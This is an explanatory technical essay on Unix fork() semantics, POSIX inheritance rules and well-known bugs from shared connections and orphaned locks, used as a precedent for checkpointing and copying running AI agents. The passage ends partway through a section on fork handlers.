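# Unix Fork and Its Bugs as a Precedent for Copying Running AI Agents

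## Copying a running program and copying a running agent

On Unix and its relatives, such as Linux and macOS, a running program calls fork() to make a second running copy of itself. According to OpenBSD's manual, the call first appeared in Version 1 of AT&T's Unix, so programmers have had some fifty years to learn which parts of a running program survive copying, and they learned much of it from bugs. For instance, if a program forks while it has a network connection open, the original and the copy share that one connection.

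Engineers now copy AI agents too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads text, asks for an action such as running a command or sending a message, and reads the result. Some developers save an agent's state so that it can recover from a crash, and others want several copies to try different solutions from the same point partway through a task. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the second use on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. With the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching from intermediate states raised the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with two attempts from a clean start. The paper concluded that agents need an operation much like Unix fork() that also covers resources fork() does not.

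### What fork() does

A program is a sequence of instructions, and a process is one running instance of it. Two people who run the same editor on one machine are running one program in two processes. The Open Group, the consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines a live process as an address space (the memory the program can use), one or more threads (each a single flow of control) running in it, and the system resources those threads need. The resources include an identifying number (the process ID), a user identity, a current directory and a set of open files.

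When a process calls fork(), the system creates a second process, called the child, and the call returns in both the child and the original process, called the parent. Both have the same data in memory and continue from the same point, but the parent receives the child's process ID as the result and the child receives 0. As Oracle's *System Interface Guide* explains, a program can use this result to tell which process it is. The code after a fork usually starts by checking the result, then does the child's work if it is 0 and the parent's work otherwise. According to *Process Creation*, a chapter of a textbook on Linux programming, the name comes from the image of a parent dividing into two copies of itself. The Open Group's *fork* calls the child an exact copy of the parent but then gives a long list of exceptions.

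According to the same text, a programmer may fork to create a second flow of control in the same program or to run a different program. In the second case, the child soon calls exec, which replaces its memory with a fresh image built from a program file. The Open Group's *environ, execl, execv, execle, execve, execlp, execvp* specifies that a successful exec never returns, because the new image overlays the one that made the call. When a user types the name of a command, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) can fork, and the child then uses exec to become that command. This soon discards most of the inherited memory, along with many possible copying errors. A forked agent can't avoid errors this way, because the copy is meant to continue from what the original held in memory.

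Copying all of a large process would be slow, so Linux uses copy-on-write. Both processes read the same stored data until one of them changes it, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, then duplicates only the page, or block of memory, being changed. If a child alters one page of a two-gigabyte memory, the kernel copies that page and leaves the rest shared. According to the Linux man page *fork(2)*, the call itself only has to duplicate the tables that show where each page is and create a record for the new process.

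### Files, locks, random numbers and checkpoints

Open files show that a copied process can be less separate from the original than it looks. A file descriptor is the number a process uses to refer to an open file, a pipe or a socket (one end of a network connection). Descriptor 1, for example, is the standard output, where a program normally prints. Each descriptor points to an open file description, the kernel's record of how the file is in use, including the current position in it. Fork copies the descriptor, but the parent and child share the description. If the parent then reads the first 100 bytes of a file, the child's next read starts at the 101st.

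A lock is a marker that gives one holder the sole right to use something until the holder releases it. Two mail programs that write to the same mailbox file take turns by locking it. This works only if it is clear which program holds the lock.

In most software, a random number generator is an algorithm that derives a stream of unpredictable-looking numbers from a stored internal state. The algorithm is deterministic, so if one state yields 41, 7 and 93, an exact copy of that state yields the same numbers. Reseeding the generator mixes fresh unpredictable data into its state, after which the copies produce different streams. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2021) points out that reseeding the kernel's generator is not enough, because many programs keep a generator of their own. Identical streams matter most when a program uses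 them to generate a nonce, a number that a protocol allows it to use only once. For example, the encryption method AES-GCM loses its security if a program encrypts two different messages with the same key and nonce. An AES-GCM nonce does not have to be random, so a unique number for each copy would be enough.

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved state from which someone can restore a program, a virtual machine or an agent, possibly several times. CRIU, a Linux checkpointing tool, writes a process's memory to files and later rebuilds the process from them. Xu and colleagues found that saving and restoring a process with two gigabytes of modified memory took 1.445 seconds, and noted that CRIU does not save the contents of the files the process was working on.

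### The parts of a running agent

One kernel can track most of a process's state, but an agent's state is usually spread across several machines with different owners.

| Part | What it is | Where it usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | Servers that run the model |
| Context | The text the model reads at each step: instructions, conversation and tool results so far | The program that runs the agent's loop |
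| Key-value cache | Intermediate results for text the model has already read, which spare it from reading the text again | Memory of the model servers |
| Sampling state | The state of the random number generator that helps pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) | Servers that run the model |
| Workspace | The files and running processes on which the agent works | A sandbox, meaning an isolated container or virtual machine |
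| Credentials | Passwords, keys and access tokens | The sandbox, or a vault outside it |
| Open sessions | Connections and logins at outside services | Partly on the agent's side, partly with the service |
| Tasks under way | Commands, requests and subordinate agents that have started and not finished | Wherever they run |

The weights are the largest item but cause the least trouble, because running the agent never changes them and any number of copies can share one set. The key-value cache is also large, and it grows with the context. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the serving software vLLM, describes a model with 13 billion parameters on a 40-gigabyte processor. The weights take up 26 gigabytes, and another 12 gigabytes of cache hold about 15,700 tokens, or roughly 0.8 megabytes per token.

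vLLM handles this memory much as Unix handles a forked process, and one of its three basic operations on a text in progress bears the name "fork". It cuts the cache into small blocks and counts how many texts use each one. Suppose a prompt fills one block and part of a second, and two answers start from it. Both answers at first point to the same two blocks. When the first answer adds a token to the half-full block, vLLM copies that block and lowers its count from two to one, so the second answer can write straight into the original. With blocks of 16 tokens, which *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives as the typical size, such a fork duplicates about 12 megabytes for this model, however long the shared prompt is. A lost cache costs only time, because the server can compute it again from the text.

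Sampling state is smaller and easier to overlook. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw usually determines which one is used. The Docs.rs documentation for *llama-cpp-4 0.3.1*, a programming interface to a tool for running models on one's own computer, lists the random number generator in the saved state alongside the key-value cache. Copying that state therefore also copies the upcoming random draws. Developers who rent a model from a provider and copy only the conversation can't do this, because they don't have the generator.

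Where an agent's context is stored depends on how its builders divided the system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put everything in one container, so losing the container meant losing the session. Anthropic's engineers then separated the system into three parts: the session, an append-only log of every event; the harness, the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests; and the sandbox. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log can differ from the context, because a harness may summarise or drop old messages before it calls the model, while the log keeps the originals. Someone who copies the log therefore still has to rebuild the context from it.

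The redesign also moved credentials. Code that the model wrote used to run in the same container as the access tokens. Anthropic now keeps the tokens for many outside tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent makes a call. A copy of the sandbox therefore doesn't contain those tokens, though it may still be able to use them through the proxy.

Other systems keep different parts of the agent outside the sandbox. *TenonAgent* (2026) keeps context, history and progress in a controller outside the sandbox and runs each action as a fresh process, so the controller can discard the sandbox between actions and rebuild it from saved files. This works only if nothing important stays in the sandbox's memory. If the agent has started a background server that later steps need, the controller keeps the sandbox running instead. In *DeltaBox* (2026), the agent's own process runs inside the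 sandbox and is saved with it, but its connection to the model goes through a network proxy outside, so a request can continue while the system takes a checkpoint.

However an agent is copied, the copy does not include the remote end of its connections. Xu and colleagues give a simple byte counter as their simplest example of the problem this causes when a saved copy is restored: both ends of an ordinary internet connection count the bytes they have exchanged, so the saved count is out of date once the remote machine has exchanged more. A login token or a web page open in a remote browser can go out of date in the same way. Copying an agent in the middle of a task causes another problem. If the agent is waiting for the response to a payment request, both copies will expect that response, although only one request was sent.

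### Restoring a checkpoint as a kind of fork

A checkpoint splits copying into two steps, saving and restoring, with any length of time between them. If the original keeps running after the save, a restore forks it by creating a second continuation of the same state. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, offers this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it run on. A developer can then start several new sandboxes from the one snapshot. DeltaBox instead uses forking to restore a checkpoint. It keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process for each checkpoint. To restore one, it kills the current agent and forks the frozen copy, which takes a few milliseconds.

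The main practical difference from fork() is the delay. A Unix child starts at the same point as its parent, but a restored copy may start hours behind an original that has since deleted files and exchanged more data over its connections. For this reason, CRIU kills the original by default after saving it. Its manual calls the option to leave the original running "pretty dangerous", and CRIU's *Advanced usage* advises anyone who uses it to make sure no network connections are open and to save the file system at the same moment.

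Stopping the original before starting the copy prevents the two from reading each other's replies or overwriting each other's files. Brooker and colleagues accept that a virtual machine restored in this way is for practical purposes the same machine, provided the operator can be sure that nobody will ever start a second one from the snapshot. But the original may have acted between the save and the stop. Say a program saves its state at 10:00 with its nonce counter at 58, sends a message with nonce 58 at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. The restored program will use 58 again, so whoever receives the messages will get the same nonce twice, even though the two continuations never ran at the same time. A shorter gap between the save and the stop leaves less to repeat. If the original stopped at the moment of the save, there is nothing to repeat, though a login may still have expired before the restore.

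Wu and colleagues put the general case in a formula. Let K be the set of parts that a checkpoint covers, sᵢ the saved state of part i, ρⱼ the state in which an uncovered part j happens to be after the restore, and W(t) the state of the outside world at the time t of the restore. The agent then resumes from

((sᵢ for i in K) ⊕ (ρⱼ for j not in K), W(t)),

where ⊕ joins the two groups of parts. The three terms can come from three different moments. Even a checkpoint that covers every part of the agent leaves W(t) in the present, because a mailbox or a bank does not go back in time with it. The mixture can also arise inside the agent. Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the project's files and keep the current conversation, or do the reverse, so the conversation may report a successful test of files that are no longer there.

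### Duplicate, share, renew or withhold

Fork() handles each part of a process in one of four ways. It duplicates some parts, such as ordinary memory, so that later changes by the parent or child stay private. It shares others, such as the position in an open file, between parent and child. It renews some, such as the process ID, by giving the child a new one. It withholds others, such as timers, which only the parent keeps.

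As with a program, each part of an agent's state can be duplicated for the copy, shared with the original, started afresh or left out. The choice looks easy for the weights, which copies can share, and for the context, which each copy needs to itself if it is to think independently. It is harder for permissions and spending limits. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for a runtime system for agents, includes both in an agent's state, along with its message queue and child agents. If an agent with a $100 budget forks into ten duplicates, they have $1,000 to spend between them unless they share one account. In Zhang's design, a copy made from a checkpoint gets back only the saved permissions that its source still holds, so restoring an old state cannot undo a later revocation.

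People who build such systems also sometimes reject Unix's choices. After fork(), both processes write to the same socket, whereas Xu and colleagues want an agent's fork to keep the two streams separate. That is reasonable, but for a live connection the service at the other end would have to cooperate. A plain snapshot of a virtual machine duplicates everything inside the machine, including random number generators and passwords, and leaves the copies to share everything outside it.

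## What the POSIX standard gives a child process

POSIX.1-2024, the current edition of the standard, gives the exceptions to exact copying in a single unsorted list. Anything POSIX defines that is not on the list, such as the user identity or the current directory, is the same in both processes. The standard does not specify how fork treats features that an operating system adds outside POSIX, so programmers have to look those up in the system's manual.

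The table sorts the main rules by treatment: duplicate, share, renew or withhold.

| Treatment | Part of the process | What the child gets |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Private memory | The contents at the moment of the fork; later changes stay with the process that makes them |
| Duplicate | File descriptors | The same numbers, except for descriptors that carry the FD_CLOFORK flag |
| Duplicate | The thread that called fork() | One copy, which continues from the call |
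| Share | Open file descriptions | The parent's own records, including the position in each file |
| Share | Message queues and semaphores (counters that processes use to take turns) | Access to the same queues and counters |
| Share | Memory that the parent mapped as shared | The same memory, so each process sees the other's changes |
| Renew | Process ID | A new and unique number |
| Renew | CPU-time clocks | Clocks that start at zero |
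| Renew | Pending signals | An empty set |
| Renew | Alarm and interval timers | No alarm running, and timers back at their initial state |
| Withhold | Process-owned file locks | None |
| Withhold | Per-process timers | None |
| Withhold | Asynchronous input and output, which runs while the program does other work | None of the operations in progress |
| Withhold | Memory locks, which keep pages in physical memory | None |
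| Withhold | All other threads | None, though their data may remain in memory |

Several of these rules prevent one event from happening twice. If a parent sets an alarm for 30 seconds and forks after 10, the alarm goes off in the parent 20 seconds later and never in the child.

A signal is a short notice to a process, such as the interrupt that a user sends by pressing Ctrl-C. To the program, a fork should seem to happen in an instant. A signal sent before that instant goes only to the parent, and a later one sent to the whole process group goes to both parent and child. On many older systems, a signal that arrived during the call reached the parent after the fork, but the child kept running because the system had emptied its set of pending signals. POSIX forbids this, though the committee warns in its notes that the fault may survive in systems that pass the conformance tests. Similarly,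 if someone tells an agent to stop while a system is copying it, the copy could miss the instruction and keep running.

### A variable and a file after the fork

Suppose a process has 1,000 pages of private memory, and one of them holds a variable x with the value 5. The system uses copy-on-write.

| Step | x in the parent | x in the child | Pages copied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent calls fork() | 5 | 5 | 0 |
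| Child reads x | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Child sets x to 9 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Child changes another variable on the same page | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Parent sets x to 6 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

At the last step the parent is the only remaining user of the original page, so the kernel doesn't need to copy it again. With a real program, the kernel would copy a few more pages, because both processes also write to their stacks, the memory that holds their current function calls. POSIX specifies only the values of x, so a slower system that copied all 1,000 pages at once would also comply.

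The kernel still has to copy the tables of page locations. For a one-gigabyte process with four-kilobyte pages, these hold 244,140 entries, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *Ghosts of Unix past, part 2*. Forking also takes longer when the memory is split into more regions. The blogger dannas (2020), in *Paper: A fork() in the road*, measured 0.09 milliseconds to fork a process with 10 separate regions and 35 milliseconds with 10,000. With 10,000 regions, vfork(), which lets the child run in the parent's memory until it calls exec, took 0.115 milliseconds.

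Files behave differently from variables. Suppose the parent opens a file of 1,000 bytes, reads some of it and forks.

| Step | Bytes the reader gets | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reads 200 bytes | 1 to 200 | 200 |
| Parent calls fork() | | 200 |
| Child reads 100 bytes | 201 to 300 | 300 |
| Parent reads 100 bytes | 301 to 400 | 400 |

The parent misses bytes 201 to 300, although its own code didn't move the position. If the child closes its descriptor, the parent can still read the file, because each process has its own descriptor. A child that needs its own position has to open the file again. The shared position is useful when a parent and child both write to one log file through the shared description, because each new line lands after the last one instead of overwriting it.

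### Who owns a file lock

If fork() duplicated a lock, two processes would hold a right meant for only one. POSIX.1-2024 has two kinds of file lock, which differ in what owns them.

A child process does not inherit its parent's process-owned locks. If a mail program locks a mailbox and then forks, the parent keeps the lock. The child shares the open file description but has no more right to the mailbox than an unrelated process, so if it requests its own exclusive lock, the request fails or waits. Oracle's *Process Forking and Locks* recommends that the child in this situation close the file and reopen it, which also gives the child a separate file position.

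Because these locks belong to the process, a program can lose one by accident even without a fork. Under the rules in The Open Group's *fcntl*, a process loses all its process-owned locks on a file as soon as it closes any descriptor for that file. Suppose the mail program locks the mailbox through descriptor 3, then calls a library function that opens the same mailbox as descriptor 4, reads a line and closes that descriptor. Closing it releases the lock, although the program still has descriptor 3 open and may be halfway through writing a message.

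The 2024 edition added OFD-owned locks, which belong to the open file description. Layton (2013), an engineer at Red Hat, had requested them. A parent and child share the description, so they share the lock. It keeps other programs out but can't make the parent and child take turns. The lock lasts until one of them explicitly releases it or both have closed every descriptor for that description. If the parent exits without unlocking while a forgotten child still has the file open, the mailbox stays locked.

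Threads use another kind of lock, held in memory, and until 2024 POSIX was unclear about who owned one after a fork. Torvald Riegel, in *mutex/rwlock ownership after fork is unclear*, argued that a lock in memory shared between processes must not end up with two owners, and he saw no reason to prefer the child. Under the 2024 text, the child does not hold such a lock. A lock in private memory is harder to handle because the child gets its own copy, still marked as taken. A system could rewrite the owner's identity in each copy, but it would first need a list of every lock the process held, which Riegel thought hardly practical. The committee left the behaviour undefined, so POSIX promises nothing about what happens if the child uses the lock. In practice, a child that tries to take it may wait forever.

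### FD_CLOFORK and _Fork()

POSIX already had a flag, FD_CLOEXEC, that closes a descriptor when a process calls exec, but a forked child holds the descriptor until then. If one thread creates a pipe while another starts a helper program, the helper's process can unintentionally hold a copy of the pipe's writing end until it calls exec. The process reading from the pipe receives end-of-file only after every process holding the writing end has closed it, so it may wait for a process that has nothing to write.

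In *Define close-on-fork flag*, Nate Karstens (2020) proposed the flag that became FD_CLOFORK, which keeps a file descriptor out of the child. A program can set it in the same call that opens the file, so no other thread can fork after the file is opened but before the flag is set.

Karstens, who worked at the electronics company Garmin, added that fork() should perhaps have closed all descriptors by default, with flags to keep some open. He saw no way to do that now without new system calls, because existing programs rely on inheriting descriptors. One commenter answered "Nonsense" and blamed the way Unix added threads. In a process with a single thread, the code that opens a file and the code that forks can't run at the same time, so the race doesn't occur.

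Linux developers refused to add the O_CLOFORK flag. Matthew Wilcox rejected Karstens's patches "and the entire concept", and Christian Brauner agreed. FreeBSD accepted the flag in July 2025 with *kern: Add support for POSIX O_CLOFORK flag* (Branco, 2025).

*FD_CLOFORK should not be preserved across exec*, by OpenBSD's Philip Guenther (2024), reported a fault in the published rule. The flag, meant to limit what a child inherits, survived exec, so a program could start with it set on its standard output and not know. If that program forked, its child would have no standard output. The next file the child opened could then take the free descriptor number, 1, and receive everything the child printed. Solaris, whose behaviour the committee had followed, began clearing the flag at exec, and the committee approved the same correction in September 2025.

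The other addition, _Fork(), concerns fork handlers, which are functions that a program or library registers through pthread_atfork(). The system runs one handler before each fork, one afterwards in the parent and one afterwards in the child. The first was supposed to take every lock and the other two to release them, so that the child would never inherit a lock held by a missing thread. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *pthread_atfork(3p)* calls this "good in theory, but in reality not practical". Every component, including libraries from other suppliers, would have to take part and agree on who handles which lock.

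_Fork() creates a child without running the fork handlers, so a program can use it safely in a signal handler, a function that may interrupt the program at any point, even halfway through reserving memory. POSIX used to require fork() to be safe there too, even though the fork handlers might do things that were not. David Butenhof, a thread architect at Hewlett-Packard who had taken part in the POSIX work, admitted this oversight when replying to Williams (2003) in *pthread_atfork() and and double-forking*. The 2024 edition moved the requirement from fork() to _Fork().

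### Why the committee rejected forkall()

When a process with several threads calls fork(), POSIX specifies that the child gets a copy of only the thread that made the call. The committee considered a second call, forkall(), that would copy every thread, but rejected it.

The committee concedes in its notes that forkall() would solve the problem of orphaned locks. If a thread holds a lock during the fork, the child gets a copy of that thread, which can release the child's copy of the lock, so no handlers are necessary. But the copied threads also continue whatever they were doing outside the process's own memory. If a thread was reading from a descriptor, both the original and its copy will read from it after the fork, unless the programmer stops the thread beforehand.

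Suppose a thread has to write ten records to a file and has written four when another thread calls forkall(). The original and the copy each write the remaining six, so the file ends up with 16 records. Oracle, whose Solaris system does offer forkall(), warns that this kind of duplicate writing can corrupt files. Before Solaris 10, fork() also copied every thread in programs that used only Solaris's own thread library. Since then it has copied only the calling thread, as POSIX requires, and programs have to call forkall() to copy them all.

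Some programmers still think the committee chose the wrong side. A participant in *Concerns regarding deprecation of "fork()" with alive threads*, a discussion among Python developers, argued that the mistake was leaving threads behind, but conceded that even forkall() can't fork the file system or the network. So the choice is between a child with broken internal state and a child that repeats work in progress. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine is like forkall() because it captures every thread. A copy of an agent that includes its running commands is also like forkall().

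### The case against fork()

*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) argued that operating systems should stop offering fork() as a basic operation. It traced fork() to a shortcut in early Unix, where the first version took only 27 lines of assembly code on a PDP-7 minicomputer because the system could already copy a process out to disk. An earlier system, Project Genie, had a fork operation that let the parent specify the child's memory but offered no way to copy it.

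Baumann and colleagues granted that fork() was convenient. It takes no arguments, whereas CreateProcess(), the equivalent call on Windows, takes ten and many optional flags. But fork() can do without arguments only because the child inherits everything by default. They counted 25 special cases in what the child inherits under the POSIX edition of the time. In their view, this default also breaks the security principle that a program should receive only the privileges it needs, since a programmer has to remember to close each file and erase each secret that the child should not have.

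The most general objection in "A fork() in the road" is that fork() "doesn't compose", meaning that it works properly only if every layer of software beneath the program cooperates. For example, standard libraries collect output text in memory and send it in batches. If a program has five characters waiting in that memory when it forks, both processes may later send them, so they appear twice. The kernel copied the memory correctly, but it couldn't detect that those bytes were output still to be sent. A process that uses a graphics processor also can't fork safely, because the operating system can't duplicate the state on the device.

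The developers of K42, a research operating system, had met this problem. They let any process fork at any time, so every kind of object that could belong to a process needed its own rule for forking, including components for long scientific computations that had no reason to fork. Some of them later wrote in "A fork() in the road" that they should have restricted the call to processes with a single thread.

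In speed tests, fork() followed by exec took longer as the parent process grew, while posix_spawn(), which starts a new program directly, took about half a millisecond whatever the parent's size.

### The replies

Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued at length about the paper in the comments on *Microsoft Research: A fork() in the road* (2019). The most persistent defender of fork(), a commenter called ecree, argued that it hurts only programs that are already badly designed. Ecree thought a large program should be split into several processes, with a small one starting the helpers and another holding most of the data. Ecree didn't object to a spawn call for simple cases, as long as fork() remained available for difficult ones.

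An opponent, Cyberax, answered with the example of a Java server that keeps tens of gigabytes in one process so that all requests can use the same data. To start one small helper with fork(), the server must prepare to duplicate its whole memory, and splitting the server into smaller processes would mean designing the system around a weakness of fork(). Another reader replied that vfork() exists for this situation.

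They also disagreed about memory reserves. After a fork, either process may change every page, so a ten-gigabyte parent could need ten gigabytes more. By default, Linux lets the fork succeed without reserving that much, and kills a process if memory later runs out. Ecree suggested that a machine with enough memory could reserve the pages at the fork and free them when the child calls exec.

Ecree's defence is a fair answer to the complaints about speed and memory use, since both depend on the size of the program. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about implicit inheritance, because a ten-megabyte program can leak a file descriptor as easily as a ten-gigabyte one.

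Dan Cross (2019), in *Fork considered harmful*, disliked the paper's tone but found its substance "largely on point". He was replying to Noel Chiappa, who had observed that fork() does two jobs: it creates a process and copies the surroundings of an existing one. The second job was simple in early Unix but has since become complex and resource-intensive. Cross described how Akaros, another research system, separated the steps. The parent created a child that could not yet run, gave it the files and settings it needed, and then started it.

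### Spawning a process with a list

The caller of posix_spawn() names a program file and can also supply file actions and attributes. File actions, such as opening a file or closing a descriptor, are carried out in order. Attributes set properties of the child, such as its user identity and how it responds to signals. The new process starts from the program file and receives none of the parent's private memory, so it can't inherit a half-finished message or a lock held by a thread that doesn't exist in the child.

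The lists don't cover everything the child receives. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *posix_spawn(3p)*, the child still gets every open descriptor unless the caller has flagged it or listed it for closing, so a programmer who forgets a descriptor leaks it, as with fork(). Attributes that the lists don't mention are the same as they would be after fork() and exec. In Akaros's method, and a similar one that Baumann and colleagues recommended for unusual cases, the child starts empty and gets only what someone puts into it, which is closer to an explicit list.

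The committee wanted posix_spawn() to make process creation possible on small machines without address-translation hardware. It aimed to cover at least half of the typical uses of fork(), not to replace it entirely. Baumann and colleagues noted that the call could not yet move a child into an isolated environment and that it reported some errors poorly. Adoption was also slow, and they cited a count in which 1,304 Ubuntu packages called fork(), compared with 41 uses of posix_spawn().

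Spawning does not help when the child has to continue from the parent's memory. The database Redis forks so that the child can write the data to disk as it stood at the fork while the parent keeps serving requests. For such uses, Baumann and colleagues wanted a way to take copy-on-write snapshots of memory without creating a process, but they admitted that existing proposals did not cover every case. Spawning has the same limit for agents. A new agent given a written brief, chosen files and named permissions would avoid most accidental inheritance, but it would have only the information in the brief and the files.

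## Connections and locks that break after a fork

Forking saves time when a program is slow to load. Phusion Passenger, which runs Ruby web applications, loads an application once in a process called the preloader. It then forks the preloader whenever it needs another worker, a process that handles visitors' requests. According to Passenger's *Spawn methods explained*, this is about ten times faster than loading the application again and saves about a third of the memory. But each worker inherits every connection that the preloader opened while loading.

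### Two workers on one connection

Phusion Passenger gives the example of an application that connects to Memcached, a server that keeps frequently used data in memory. The preloader opens the connection, so all its workers share one socket. Joe and Jane visit the site at the same time. Worker 1 starts to send the command FETCH for Joe, but after two letters the system switches to worker 2, which starts to send FETCH for Jane. After worker 2's first letter, Memcached has received FEF, which doesn't begin any command it recognises, so it returns an error.

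Replies can get mixed up even if every command arrives whole. Redis answers the commands on a connection in order, and its replies don't identify the commands they answer. The client matches the first reply to its first command, which works only if nothing else is reading from the connection. In this example, both workers look up their visitor's email address over a shared Redis connection.

| Step | Replies waiting on the socket | Result |
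|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 requests Joe's address | None | |
| Worker 2 requests Jane's address | None | |
| Redis answers both | Joe's, then Jane's | |
| Worker 2 reads one reply | Jane's | Jane sees Joe's address |
| Worker 1 reads one reply | None | Joe sees Jane's address |

Neither worker reports an error, because each gets a well-formed reply of the kind it expected. If worker 2 had read both replies at once, worker 1 would have waited for a reply that never came. A worker can also read part of a reply and leave the rest for another worker, which is easier to notice because the fragments make no sense. MongoDB's *Refreshing replica set from a forked process sometimes causes BSON error* may describe this problem. After a team turned on Passenger's forking in production, its workers failed to decode data from the database a few dozen times a day.

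A shared log file is much less of a problem. The workers' lines may get mixed together, but no worker needs to read a reply from the file.

These faults are hard to find because the workers look independent. One Ruby programmer printed the Redis client object in each worker and concluded that each had its own. Eric Wong replied that if the client connects before the fork, all the children use the same socket. The objects were separate copies in memory, but they shared one connection.

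A program that shares a connection after a fork can still pass a test. In *Using connection after fork*, Peter Eisentraut (2004) asked about a program whose children all used a database connection opened by their parent. He thought this could not work, but its developer said he had tested it successfully. Perhaps the children in the test never used the connection at the same time. If each child finishes reading its reply before the next one sends a request, the replies don't get mixed up until the site is busy enough for requests to overlap.

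An encrypted connection usually fails outright when both workers send data on it. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, divides data into records, and each side counts the records it has sent and received. The sender uses its count to protect each record, so the receiver's check succeeds only if its own count matches. Suppose the application forks after sending 20 records. Worker 1 sends record 21 and the server accepts it. Worker 2's count is still 20, so it also sends a record 21, but the server checks it as record 22. The check fails and the server closes the connection, which cuts off both workers.

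TLS makes a silent swap of replies less likely but doesn't rule it out. Both workers have the same keys and the same count of received records, so either can decrypt the first reply after the fork. The connection also loses secrecy if it uses AES-GCM under TLS 1.3. The record number determines the nonce, so the two workers can encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce.

### Opening connections after the fork

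The usual remedy is for each worker to open its own connections. Passenger lets the developer supply code that runs in every new worker and can replace the inherited connection with a fresh one. *Correctly Establishing Postgres Connections in Forked Environments*, which the hosting company Heroku updated in June 2026, tells developers to connect after the fork so that each process has its own connection.

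Developers can reopen only the connections they know about, and a library may have opened one without their knowledge. Passenger automatically reopens the primary connection of ActiveRecord, the database library most Rails applications use, but leaves any others to the developer. Phusion Passenger's documentation suggests turning forking off and loading every worker separately to find out whether forking is causing a fault.

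In May 2009, PostgreSQL's developers added a warning to the manual for libpq, the database's client library. The warning, which appears in *libpq is not thread safe*, is that forking with open connections can have "unpredictable results" because parent and child share the same sockets. It does not apply if the child only goes on to call exec. The developers had considered a fork handler that would close the inherited connections in the child. But libpq kept no list of its open connections, so the handler would have had no way to find them, according to a message quoted by Bruce Momjian, who added the warning.

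A library can also detect the mistake. In *Detecting libpq connections improperly shared via fork()*, Freund and Farina (2012) discussed storing the ID of the process that opened a connection. Before using the connection, libpq would compare the stored ID with the current process ID and report an error if they differed. This works because fork() gives the child a new process ID. The check takes little compute, but the library has to make it everywhere it uses a connection. The team with the decoding errors was using MongoDB's Ruby driver, which was also supposed to detect forks.

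### SQLite and the danger of closing a connection

SQLite is a database library that runs inside the program, without a server. It reads and writes an ordinary file and uses file locks to take turns with other processes. An SQLite "connection" is a set of records in the program's memory plus some open files. After a fork, the child's copy of those records may list a lock on the database file that the child doesn't hold, because under POSIX a child doesn't inherit its parent's process-owned locks. If both processes then write to the file, they can corrupt it.

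SQLite's guide to how database files can become corrupt says that a child process should never use a connection inherited from its parent. The child also shouldn't close the connection with sqlite3_close(), the library's normal closing function, because that function's clean-up may delete data the parent still needs. The child may safely close the underlying file descriptor. To use the database, it can open a new connection, but it must first get rid of the old one carefully, which takes "special procedures" in SQLite's *fork test*, a demonstration program.

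SQLite (2018) added the warning to this guide in April 2018, but the fault still caused damage six years later. In August 2024 a user reported corrupt database files in an application that used Solid Queue, a Ruby system for running background jobs. The maintainers of the Ruby library for SQLite reproduced the corruption by forking a process with open databases. According to sqlite3-ruby's *Automatically close database connections when carried across fork()* (2024), the corruption became much more likely after version 2.0.0 improved how the library freed memory. The change had this effect because the child process was cleaning up things that the parent was still using.

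SQLite's developers advised closing every connection before forking. The Ruby maintainers tried this in Rails, but their first version wasn't safe in a program with several threads. A safe version would have had to pause all database activity, close the connections and only then fork, which would have interrupted the parent's work for the child's benefit. Instead, they had the child discard inherited connections that could write to the database. The child closes the files and frees what memory it safely can, but never calls sqlite3_close(), so it leaks some memory until it exits. sqlite3-ruby calls this a "best-effort" measure that can't prevent corruption in every case.

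### A lock without a thread to release it

Locks in memory can also break after a fork, even when no server or file is involved. Python's logging module, which programs use to record what they are doing, has such locks so that two threads don't write a message at the same time. Python developer Smith (2009) reported that a program could freeze if one thread was logging while another forked.

| Step | Lock in the parent | Lock in the child |
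|---|---|---|
| Thread A takes the lock to write a message | Held by A | |
| Thread B calls fork() | Held by A | Marked as held, but A doesn't exist here |
| Thread A finishes and releases the lock | Free | Still marked as held |
| The child tries to log a message | Free | The child waits for ever |

*Why your multiprocessing Pool is stuck (it's full of sharks!)*, by Itamar Turner-Trauring, shows this with a short Python program. One thread in the parent logs messages continuously while the program repeatedly starts a pool of workers with the multiprocessing module, each time having one worker log a single message. When he ran it on Linux, the first two rounds finished and the third froze.

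The program freezes only if the fork happens while another thread holds the lock. That is often a very short time, so a program may run correctly for months. Smith noted that a heavily loaded machine makes the freeze more likely, because a thread may have to wait for the processor while it holds the lock. In 2020, Turner-Trauring proposed changing how Python starts workers. Writing as itamarst (2020) in *multiprocessing's default posix start method of 'fork' is broken*, he described a scientist who had been stuck for two weeks on a program that locked up. Other users added their own cases, including one whose program froze occasionally until a change made it freeze every time, probably because the workers now logged sooner after the fork.

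The programmer may not know that the program has threads. Importing NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, starts a pool of them in the background, according to *Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well*, a discussion among Python developers.

Marking the lock as free in the child would end the wait, but the data it protects may be only half updated. For instance, thread A may have raised a list's count from four to five but not yet stored the fifth item. If another thread forks at that moment, the child gets a list with a count of five but only four items. Thread A would have stored the missing item a moment later, but the fork doesn't copy thread A into the child.

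### Fork handlers that caused a new deadlock

Fork handlers are meant to prevent this by taking every lock before the fork and releasing them all afterwards in both processes. The forking thread has to wait for other threads to release the locks, so no thread can be halfway through a protected change when the fork happens, and the child's data is consistent.

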